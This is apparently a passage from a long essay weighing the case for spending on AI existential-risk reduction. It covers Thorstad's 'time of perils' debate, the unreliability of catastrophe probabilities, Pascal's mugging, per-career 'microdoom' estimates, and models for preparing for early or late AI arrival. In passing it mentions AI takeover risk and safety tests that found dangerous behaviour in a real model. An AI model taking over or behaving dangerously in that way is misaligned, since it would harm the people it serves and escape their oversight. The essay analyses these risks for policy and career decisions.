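The example shows why returns diminish, but not how quickly they diminish for work on AI risk. If the affordable work left most of the risk in place, the two versions would lead to very different budgets. The versions also differ on refuges that would let a few survivors rebuild but would do little for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley would fund these refuges up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. An average of $5 a year per American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

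### If the risk stays high

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, but questions how many there will be. His *High risk, low reward* addresses people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. He argues that the first belief undermines the second, although the two seem to support each other. If humanity survives this century but faces the same danger in every later century, it probably won't last long enough for a vast number of future people to exist.

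The simplest version of the model assumes that each century humanity survives is equally valuable and carries the same risk, r. Surviving the present century then gains an average of 1/r centuries, including this one, or five centuries if r is 20%. Eliminating this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by r, so it is worth r × 1/r, or one century, whatever the value of r.

In the example, five centuries with 10 billion people in each contain 50 billion future lives instead of 100 trillion. The programme now saves an average of 25 million future lives and 4 million people alive today. It therefore saves about six times as many future lives as present ones, down from more than 10,000 times as many. Even a very low risk adds up over a long enough period. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which leaves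 humanity less than a 0.005% chance of lasting a billion years.

Thorstad says longtermists' best response is the "time of perils" hypothesis that today's high risk is temporary and that humanity, if it survives, will soon be almost completely safe for good. AI is a natural candidate for such a temporary danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them, from step risks, such as the arrival of superintelligence, which come with a single transition. If that transition goes well, the resulting AI could also protect people from other dangers. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell adds that people might spread so far through space that no single disaster could reach them all.

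Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. Chappell replies that it doesn't have to be likely for the stakes to be high. Suppose there is a 1% chance that surviving this century leads to 10,000 safe centuries, and a 99% chance that it leads to only five. The average is about 105 centuries, and almost all of that comes from the 1% chance. To show that the stakes are low, Thorstad would have to show that a safe future is extremely improbable, not just that the evidence for it is inconclusive.

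Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism. He objects that people who use it assign a figure like 1% to a surprising claim without giving much evidence for it. Chappell's arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the 1%, which is itself a strong claim. In this example, the risk has to fall from 20% per century to about 0.01% and stay there for roughly a million years. Aligned AI could bring this about, but, as Chappell acknowledges, it could also concentrate so much power that someone abuses it. A reader who can't settle on a probability for the hypothesis can't settle on a value for the longtermist version. This dispute doesn't affect the present-generation version, because it doesn't count those future centuries.

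### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Both versions still need a probability of catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any of the existing estimates. An insurer can use records of similar drivers to justify a forecast about one driver, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and how societies respond to it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that the trend in deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe today's systems, not the ones people are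 worried about.

That leaves forecasters' judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say a good track record can't show that it is trustworthy. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give any event less than a 1% chance. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than someone who also got the rare events right. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who already worry about it are more likely to join the groups that make the forecasts.

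Estimates of the risk differ. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If these risks are spread evenly over time, they come to about 0.4% and 0.05% per decade. In Jones's model, a 0.5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, while a 0.1% risk justifies spending nothing. Whether the model justifies any spending could therefore depend on which group's estimate is used.

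One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay commented that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. A government that declines to estimate it must still decide what to do. The programme in the example breaks even at a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. A government that rejects it because the probability is unknowable has the same policy as one that is sure the chance is below 0.2%.

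Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom on the basis of a speculative number. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban on releasing open AI models, which would impose large costs on particular people. It is a weaker objection to a research programme that costs each citizen $50 a year.

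Their objection also applies more to the second of the two 10% estimates behind the country's 1%. They accept that people can usefully forecast clearly defined AI milestones and build a record of doing so, but nobody has a record of forecasting whether transformative AI leads to catastrophe. Better evidence about timelines would improve Tomas's first estimate without making the second any less uncertain.

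In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, wants experts to report how much they don't know. Lohn uses the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four could. Someone asked for a single probability of rolling a star might say one in three, which hides the range from one in six to four in six.

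An expert who gives AI a 25% chance of causing extinction might have strong evidence on both sides, or almost no evidence on either. Lohn suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. This would show whether people disagree about the danger or about how much anyone knows. It wouldn't determine how much the country should spend, and Lohn says the new numbers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable. He also notes that admitting ignorance could strengthen the case for action, because it makes catastrophe harder to rule out.

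### Waiting for better evidence

A government that distrusts all these numbers might prefer to wait for better ones. Suppose the country delays its programme by ten years, and the programme reduces the risk by 5%, but only in the years it runs. Tomas spreads his risk evenly, so on his forecast the delay saves $50 billion and loses half the benefit, or $250 billion. Ruth puts 70 of her 85 percentage points in the first ten years, so on her forecast the country loses more than four-fifths of the benefit.

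New evidence might show during those ten years that the risk was negligible, in which case waiting would have saved the country money. But if it had started immediately, it could have cancelled the programme when the evidence came in, wasting at most the $50 billion it had already spent. Waiting makes more sense when early work is much less useful than later work. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a reason to expect some difference, since researchers will know better which techniques matter as superintelligence gets closer. Even so, it guesses that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, from 50% in 2022. On that very uncertain guess, a five-year pause in research would leave the risk five points higher if the arrival date stayed the same.

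Ord objects in his Forethought essay that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive will probably last until events are already under way, when governments will have time for little more than knee-jerk responses. In his view, choosing to wait means choosing one of the bluntest and least effective options.

Some useful evidence comes before anyone has built a Superhuman AI Researcher. METR's findings about Anthropic, for example, changed forecasts in November 2026. But the AI Futures Project now expects one to be built during 2027, which leaves enough time to redirect existing researchers and far too little to train new ones. Evidence about whether such systems would cause a catastrophe may come even later, because some of the most informative tests need systems capable of causing one.

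## When is the chance of making a difference too small?

The country's programme lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.95%, so it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing one. Suppose Tomas is one of 20,000 people who work on it for the full twenty years and contribute equally. His own work then has a 1 in 40 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The programme is good value for the country, but the world would almost certainly turn out the same if Tomas had done something else.

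People often confuse the three probabilities in this example: a 1% chance that the catastrophe happens if nobody acts, a 1 in 2,000 chance that society's effort prevents it, and a 1 in 40 million chance that one person's work does. When critics call AI risk work a Pascal's mugging, they often mean that one person's chance is too small, and defenders often reply that the risk is large.

### The mugger's offer

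Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal refuses because he finds the larger promise much harder to believe.

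The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant, and Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this, the mugger offers to add 1,000 quadrillion happy days to Pascal's life in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 happy days and the loss is only one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. His mistake was arguably to fix the probability before he heard the promise, which let the mugger choose a number of days large enough to outweigh it.

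Some arguments for reducing existential risk look a lot like this. A reader of *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* (Wiblin, 2015) quotes one from a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, who imagines trillions of digital minds living across the cosmos. If there is even a 1% chance of that future, he argues, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives today. A payoff that large would make the work a good bet almost no matter how unlikely it was to help.

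Cohen brings up the mugging in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety* while criticizing people who say AI will inevitably lead to armageddon. If a mugger claims to be an alien in need, Cohen's answer is to ask for evidence. A planet that paid every such con artist would soon have nothing left for a real alien.

Wiblin replies that most people who work on AI risk don't rely on enormous payoffs, because they think their chance of affecting the outcome is low but real, like a voter's. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* instead points to how likely people in AI safety think human extinction is. Asked about the next decade, they gave figures like 10%, 20% and 50%, but never one in a sextillion. The paper argues that a 10% chance isn't Pascalian, because people reason about such chances all the time.

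### Why a high risk doesn't settle the question

In April 2026, Shulman's co-author Elliott Thornley objected to this second defence in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks there is a 1 in a bajillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, but the stranger points out that the fate of 10 bajillion people depends on the coin. When the passer-by says that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

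That reply is unconvincing because the chance of hell is about 50% whether or not the passer-by pays, and the decision depends on how much paying would change that chance. *On expected utility, part 2* invites the same confusion when it defends devoting a career to a 1% existential risk by pointing to how much the future is worth. The 1% is the size of the risk, and the career might have a one in a thousand or a one in a trillion chance of preventing it.

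Thornley still thinks that AI risk work passes his test. He says the outcome is unsettled and most of his readers are at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. But being able to reach those people doesn't establish how likely anyone is to change their minds, and people who want the opposite can reach them the same way.

One reader replied that the argument is usually about what society or the US government should do, and that people who accept that the risk is high generally assume a government could do a lot about it. Thornley agreed that this is safe to assume of governments. But he had mostly heard the argument used to reassure individuals who worried that they were being mugged into a career, and he thought the same assumption about one person was far too doubtful to leave unstated.

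Another reader changed the story so that many wallets, handed over together, are certain to save everyone. If each person refuses because their own wallet almost certainly makes no difference, everyone goes to hell. This is a good reply when a person's chance is small because many people share the work. It doesn't help in Thornley's original story, because if the stranger is lying, many wallets achieve no more than one. Tomas's chance is 1 in 40 million mostly because he shares the work with 20,000 people. The whole programme has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and few people would call a country foolish for acting on that.

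### What one career might achieve

In an earlier exchange on the same subject, a commenter guessed that one person working on AI safety lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by at most about 50 in a million. With 8 billion lives at stake, the expected gain is 8 billion × 0.00005 = 400,000 lives. If it costs $5,000 to save a life through charity, someone would have to donate $2 billion to do as much good.

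The figure comes from *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The model assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that each new person adds less than the one before, so that the total reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of people. The effect of one more person is then roughly:

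Reduction in risk = 0.20 ÷ (ln 100,000 × number of people already working)

With 350 people already working, this is 0.20 ÷ (11.5 × 350), or about 50 in a million. The author got 49 and calls the models "extremely naive and simple". On this curve, the first 350 people had already lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, half of what 100,000 people would achieve, but nobody has shown that they did. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, which offers a similar calculator, says that nobody has measured how much safety research helps.

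The field has also grown. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts it at 1,000 to 2,000 people, which lowers the figure to between 9 and 17 in a million. The original model also assumes a risk above 20%, which is far too high for Tomas. On the assumptions used for the country's programme, his chance of catastrophe over the next twenty years is 1% and Ruth's is 8.5%. The last two rows below assume that 100,000 people would halve each of these risks.

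| Version of the model | Risk that 100,000 people would remove | People already working | Chance that one more person prevents a catastrophe | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 points | 350 | 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Larger field | 20 points | 1,500 | 1 in 86,000 | 93,000 |
| Ruth | 4.25 points | 1,500 | 1 in 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Tomas | 0.5 points | 1,500 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |

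Tomas's odds are better here than in the country's programme because this model assumes that the work achieves much more. They are still about 175 times worse than the figure people quote.

Wiblin's 2015 estimate used different assumptions. He imagined someone who believes there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance that more and earlier work could make it safe. A team of five, working for their whole careers, would contribute 1% of that 30%. Multiplying these gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 60 in a million for each member. Wiblin thought the 1% was reasonable because five people would have increased the effort at the time by 20%. Today they would increase a field of 1,500 by a third of 1%. If the benefit is proportional to the field's percentage growth, each person's chance drops to about 1 in a million.

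These figures are all averages, and people's contributions probably differ a lot. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* also includes an estimate that assumes 10% of the people have 90% of the impact. Under that assumption, the average person in a field of 350 averts 286 microdooms, but the median person averts only 31.

Suppose Tomas could instead earn enough to give away $50,000 a year for forty years. At $5,000 per life, his donations would save 400 people, and they would almost certainly save at least a good number of them. His career in AI safety would save nearly six times as many on average, but would almost certainly save nobody.

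### Seatbelts, votes and engine failures

The commenter who proposed 50 in a million still finds a chance that small Pascalian. They wouldn't devote their life to a religion for such a small chance of infinite bliss or of avoiding infinite hell, even though the stakes would be infinitely larger than those of AI. Someone asked whether entering a lottery with a good average return and a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning would also be Pascalian. The commenter answered that it depends on how much of their time and money they have to stake. They think voting is fine because it takes little of either, but spending a whole career on nuclear policy also seems Pascalian to them.

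Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that people act on much smaller chances without anyone thinking they have been fooled. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still train for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off, though any one of these precautions prevents very few crashes. The chance that an asteroid big enough to devastate the planet hits Earth in a given century is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, and most people are glad that someone is watching for one. Lewis suggests that nobody should dismiss a chance of 1 in a million or more as Pascalian, which would include Ruth's 1 in 400,000, but leaves open what to do about smaller chances, such as Tomas's 1 in 3.5 million.

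Some ordinary precautions also fall below that line. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at about 1 in 100 million, yet wearing a seatbelt is still sensible. In an election with more than 10 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result can be less than 1 in a million. Lewis notes that a vote can still be worth thousands of dollars to society, because a better government benefits everyone in the country.

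Lewis also points out that the size of a chance depends on how someone divides the action. He estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. For someone who did this every day for eighty years, the chance would be about 1 in 5. Someone who ignored small probabilities could accept the risk of each crossing and still end up with a very dangerous habit.

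Wearing a seatbelt and voting show that a small chance of making a difference doesn't by itself make an action foolish. But they take only seconds or an hour, so they don't address the objection to staking a whole career on a small chance. Building inspectors are a closer comparison, because they may spend decades making already unlikely collapses slightly less likely. Lewis thinks work on existential risk could be similar, a team effort in which nobody expects to prevent a catastrophe personally. However, unlike engineers, who can learn from a long record of collapses, AI researchers have no record of AI catastrophes.

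One reader of Lewis's essay thinks this difference determines whether a probability is Pascalian. If astronomers had good evidence that a tracking programme had a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, it would be reasonable to use that number directly, but a probability that someone has more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The reader cites an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that people should sharply reduce such estimates, and by more when the promised benefit is greater. This would also have protected Pascal from the mugger. Lewis agrees that weak evidence matters, but would reduce the number by some factor and then take the result at face value. Dividing by ten would leave Tomas with 230 expected lives, fewer than the 400 he could save by giving, while Ruth would still have 2,000.

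### Accepting tiny chances or ignoring them

None of these examples shows what to do as the chance keeps shrinking and the possible benefit keeps growing. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson uses the name Fanaticism for the view that a chance of a good enough outcome is better than any certain but modest good, however small the chance. He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria for certain or on research into computers made from an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Wilkinson's own intuition is to save the person from malaria, but he argues that the alternatives to Fanaticism are worse.

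*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous payoffs. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of an unimaginably long life, and dies that night.

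The person can respond in three ways. They can accept every swap, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, and which is almost the same as Wilkinson's Fanaticism. They can refuse one, which means that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timid. Or they can say each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first, which breaks the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

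The simplest timid rule is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But the result then depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below it. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties.

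This avoids the problem of description, but timid theories have other problems. Suppose a theory prefers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. Almost everyone would think it an improvement to change the first gamble to a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 changes of this kind, the gamble has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change was an improvement, so the final gamble should be better than the first, but the theory denies this. If a theory is timid because it caps total value, it could also imply that helping hundreds of millions of poor people today is almost worthless because of good things that happened long ago in distant galaxies.

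Reckless theories have a different problem, which is that they rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any guaranteed finite one. Wilkinson responds to the objection that such results are absurd by arguing that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk at all. This is a reason to distrust the habit of treating small chances as zero. But 1% is vastly larger than the probabilities on the devil's last tickets, so the study doesn't show that people's intuitions about those are wrong.

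Someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today doesn't need to accept Fanaticism to work on AI risk. They only have to decide whether a chance like 1 in 400,000 is worth acting on. The most they could save is those 8 billion lives, so if the chance is small enough, giving to malaria charities does more expected good. Someone who also counts 100 trillion future people can justify working for a one in a billion reduction in risk, and for even smaller reductions if they raise their estimate of the future population. Their argument does depend on being willing to act on very small probabilities.

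A compromise between these positions is also possible. Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that dislike of risk, or of unknown probabilities, can give a donor good reason to divide their money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. Similarly, Tomas could keep an ordinary job and split his donations between AI safety and malaria prevention.

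### The chance of doing harm

So far the worst result of a career in AI safety has been that it achieves nothing. One reader objected that this is where Thornley's comparison fails, because the stranger in the alley either helps or does nothing, whereas people who work on AI risk could also make a catastrophe more likely. Research that makes models more reliable, for example, can also make them more useful and speed up their development. The reader added that most people in the field think some respected projects are raising the risk, but disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted that anyone choosing this work should take the chance of harm into account. For one person:

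Net chance of helping = chance that the work prevents a catastrophe − chance that it causes one

If the first chance is 50 in a million and the second is 40 in a million, the net chance is 10 in a million, and the expected gain drops from 400,000 lives to 80,000. If the second chance is 60 in a million, the career has an expected loss of 80,000 lives. Nobody can currently estimate either chance precisely enough to tell which case applies, so a person needs specific reasons to think their project helps.

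One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable has written that they expect this work to reduce existential risk overall, but see about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake. Suppose the job lowers the risk by 50 in a million if the employee is right. It is then worth doing on average as long as the increase in risk if they are wrong is less than three times as large, or 150 in a million, since 0.75 × 50 = 0.25 × 150.

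Tiny chances of harm are easy to find. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour), a stranger in a pub persuades Pascal's descendant that buying the stranger a £2 pint has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving humanity from a plague. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives on average. Even after Pascal allows for a 99% chance that something else wipes humanity out later, it saves a tenth of a life on average, or one life for every £20.

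The stranger then tells Pascal that all his other choices work the same way. If he drives to one shop, he might hit a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that shopping elsewhere could be just as dangerous for some other far-fetched reason, so the risks cancel out. The stranger says they are very unlikely to cancel exactly, and with so many lives at stake, even the smallest difference decides where he should shop. A person who multiplies every probability by the value of the whole future has no easy answer. Someone who reduces weakly supported probabilities, as Lewis would, can ignore the diplomat and still take seriously a safety test that has found dangerous behaviour in a real model.

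People who especially dislike making things worse might give extra weight to the harm they could cause. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, has some sympathy for this approach but warns that it may lead to doing nothing, because almost any action could backfire. The approach also depends on what counts as doing nothing. A student who stays out of AI safety has clearly left things as they were, but for a researcher already at an AI company, the default could be either to stay or to leave.

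## Should effort go to early or late arrival?

A person who decides to work on AI risk has to choose which arrival dates for transformative AI to prepare for. The choice depends on how likely each date is and on leverage, meaning how much difference one person's work would make if AI arrived then. Most arguments about leverage start from how many other people will have time to help. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, nearly everyone who will ever work on making it safe has already started or is about to, whereas if it arrives in 2045, today's primary school children will have had time to join the field.

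### Why one more person matters less in a bigger effort

In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt works out how much the size of the total effort should matter. He assumes that a certain amount of effort solves a problem and that anything less achieves nothing. People can estimate that amount fairly well for some problems, such as giving every child a laptop, but may not know it to within a factor of ten for others, such as describing human values precisely.

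Suppose that making AI safe could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and that the true figure is equally likely to lie between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. There are four such steps, so each has a 25% chance. A total of 100 researcher-years then gives a 25% chance of success, 1,000 gives 50% and 10,000 gives 75%. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty, y is the highest and z is the total effort:

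Chance of success = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

The value of one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve, which has the same form as the microdoom formula:

Extra chance of success = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x))

If people do 1,000 researcher-years of work before they need the solution, one more adds about a 1 in 9,200 chance of finding it, compared with about 1 in 92,000 if they do 10,000. These totals include work that hasn't started yet. A researcher-year from 2027 still counts in 2045, but by then it is a much smaller part of the total.

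This pattern does not hold when people know more about the difficulty. If a solution needs at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing on top of the uncertain research, neither 500 nor 501 researcher-years in total will achieve anything. If AI arrives early, there could then be too little time for extra work to help. Cotton-Barratt warns that his conclusions about AI could change substantially if returns diminish at a different rate.

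### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In his 2015 report, early arrival meant roughly human-level general AI by 2035, and late arrival meant the 50 years after that. The simpler of his two models counts only the direct effect of the work:

Value of early work ÷ value of late work = (probability of early ÷ late arrival) × (relevance of today's work to early ÷ late AI) × (total effort before late ÷ early arrival)

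The relevance term reflects that people understand a nearby problem better than a distant one. The total effort for late arrival goes in the numerator because a larger total makes each unit of effort worth less. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates.

| Input | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 8 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
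| Relevance of today's work, early ÷ late | 5 | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort before arrival, late ÷ early | 5 | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| Effort already made by 2015, late ÷ early | 5 | 1–10 | 3 |

Putting the medians into the direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work on late AI, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

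The direct model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. In practice, a good paper or a new research group attracts more people. Cotton-Barratt's growth model takes this to the opposite extreme. It assumes that the total effort on each problem grows exponentially, so that someone who raises the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher until AI arrives. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same chance of success whatever the total, so the arrival date stops mattering. The value of a unit of work now depends on how much it adds in percentage terms, and it adds more to whichever problem has had less work so far:

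Value of early work ÷ value of late work = (probability of early ÷ late arrival) × (effort so far on late ÷ early AI)

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late work was worth about one and a half times as much as early work.

In the direct model, the inputs other than probability multiply to 15, so early work is better unless early arrival is less than a fifteenth as likely as late arrival. In the growth model, early work is better only if early arrival is at least a third as likely as late arrival. For someone sure that AI would arrive within the 70 years, these thresholds correspond to a 6% and a 25% chance of early arrival. The 2015 median corresponds to 18%, which is between the two thresholds, so the models disagree.

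Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie somewhere between the models. He concludes that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also concludes, more tentatively, that the field should do more for early arrival. The estimates can't support much more than that, because the ratio in the direct model ranges from 0.12, using the lowest answer to every question, to 153, using the highest.

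The factor of ten for total effort has another problem. An extra unit of effort is worth one over the total, so that is the quantity to average, as Cotton-Barratt notes. Suppose early arrival leaves time for 1,000 researcher-years, and late arrival leaves time for either 1,000 or 19,000, with equal probability. The average late total is 10,000, ten times the early one. But the average of 1/1,000 and 1/19,000 is about 1/1,900, so the advantage of early work is only a factor of 1.9. The direct model's answer then falls from 3.3 to 0.63. The field could be small even if AI arrives late. In his Forethought essay, Ord worries that if many years pass without transformative AI, people will regard warnings about it as discredited.

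### Today's forecasts and today's field

The probability ratio has changed the most since 2015. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 63% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before January 2033. Even if all the remaining probability fell after 2035, early arrival would be 1.7 times as likely as late arrival, which matches the highest answer Cotton-Barratt received. Early work would then come out ahead in both models, by factors of about 25 and 5. Kokotajlo and the other forecasters in Lifland and colleagues have since moved their dates earlier.

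However, 2035 is no longer a very useful dividing line. Cotton-Barratt put it where he thought the best strategies might diverge, and invited readers to move it. Someone deciding today between projects that take months and ones that take many years might divide the future around 2030 or 2031. The next table does this for three forecasts of transformative AI and keeps the other inputs from 2015.

| Forecast | Early arrival | Late arrival | Probability ratio | Direct model | Growth model |
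|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 2% by the end of 2030 | 8% in 2031–2046 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Ord | 20% within 5 years | 70% in 5–100 years | 0.29 | 4.3 | 0.86 |
| Ruth | 50% by the end of 2030 | 35% in 2031–2046 | 1.43 | 21 | 4.3 |

Tomas and Ord disagree greatly about how likely transformative AI is in the next twenty years, but the models give them almost the same answer about whether to prepare for early or late arrival. The models use only the ratio of early to late probability, and Tomas's ratio is similar to Ord's even though he thinks both are unlikely. The low overall probability affects whether Tomas should work on AI risk at all, but not which arrival date he should prepare for if he does.

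The field is also much larger now, so one more person adds less than before, but this is true whether AI comes early or late. The comparison between two arrival dates depends on how much the field grows between them. If it grows by 20% a year, it will be 1.2¹² = 8.9 times as large in 2040 as in 2028, so the factor of ten from 2015 still looks reasonable. With growth of 10% a year the factor would be about 3, and with 40% it would be 57.

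Work done today is probably more relevant if transformative AI arrives early. If it comes in 2028, it will probably resemble the models that researchers can already test. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote his essay, there were no large language models or transformers, the design they rely on. AI that arrives nine years from now could be just as different from today's.

However, past effort is probably a reason to prefer late work. In 2015, by the median estimate, three times as much work had gone into late AI as into early AI, but much recent research is on current models. If early AI has now had three times as much work as late AI, the growth model gives Ruth 1.43 ÷ 3 = 0.48, so she should prefer late work even though she thinks early arrival is more likely.

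### What hedging means here

Ord defines hedging as giving early arrival more effort than its probability alone would warrant. The usual argument for doing this is that an extra unit of work on early arrival has a higher expected value, so it doesn't rely on any dislike of risk. In finance, by contrast, people hedge to limit their losses and usually accept a lower expected profit in return.

Suppose a community of 100 people thinks AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. Each person can contribute one unit of work to preparing for either scenario. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic and the two scenarios are otherwise alike. If nobody else ever joins, the best split matches the probabilities, with 20 people preparing for early AI and 80 for late AI.

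Now suppose that people who join after the early period will add another 300 units to the late problem. The total is then 400 units, and a fifth of that, 80 units, should still go to early AI. Only today's community can supply those 80 units, so 80 of its 100 people should prepare for early AI, even though it has only a 20% chance of happening. With that split, an extra unit is worth the same on either problem, since 0.20 ÷ 80 = 0.80 ÷ 320. If newcomers will add 400 units or more, all 100 people should work on early AI now.

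If 95 of the 100 already work on early AI and newcomers will add only 300 units, the same calculation implies that the next person to choose should work on late AI. A government that especially wants to avoid being caught unprepared might also hedge in the financial sense, doing more for early arrival than this calculation supports.

Each person can specialise in whatever they do best rather than split their time in this way, because one person's work hardly changes either total. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but that individuals needn't cover them all. He also warns people against choosing the plan they would least regret. Someone whose long project suddenly becomes obsolete may feel like a "chump", but the project could still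 have been the best choice on the evidence they had.

### Greenblatt's case for aiming early

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord's essay in 2026, agreed with much of it, including the advice to plan for a broad range of dates. But he thinks most people in the field, or at least most of its best workers, should focus on early arrival. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

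He argues partly that early scenarios are more neglected, as in Cotton-Barratt's direct model. He adds that they are easier to plan for because less will have changed by then, and that people think more clearly about concrete, nearby problems. Ord accepts some of this, and told Wiblin that work on early arrival has the advantage of being more concrete and more neglected.

Greenblatt also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, and that most work does more good when the danger is greater. He says this depends on his views about the level of risk. For example, suppose a piece of work multiplies the odds of avoiding takeover by 1.5. If takeover risk is 20% with early arrival and 3% with late arrival, the work lowers the risk by 5.7 percentage points if arrival is early and 1 point if it is late. But if the risk is 95% with early arrival and 60% with late arrival, the work lowers it by 2.3 points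 if arrival is early and 10 points if it is late. Work of this kind lowers the risk most when the risk is near 50%.

Delaney draws a similar contrast. People who think catastrophe is unlikely overall may find that most of the danger comes from unusually early arrival. If early arrival has a 30% probability and a 20% risk of catastrophe, and late arrival has a 70% probability and a 3% risk, early arrival accounts for about three-quarters of the total risk. People who think catastrophe is very likely may expect humanity to survive mainly if AI comes late, and could do more good by preparing for that case. So people with the same timeline can have good reason to prepare for different arrival dates if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

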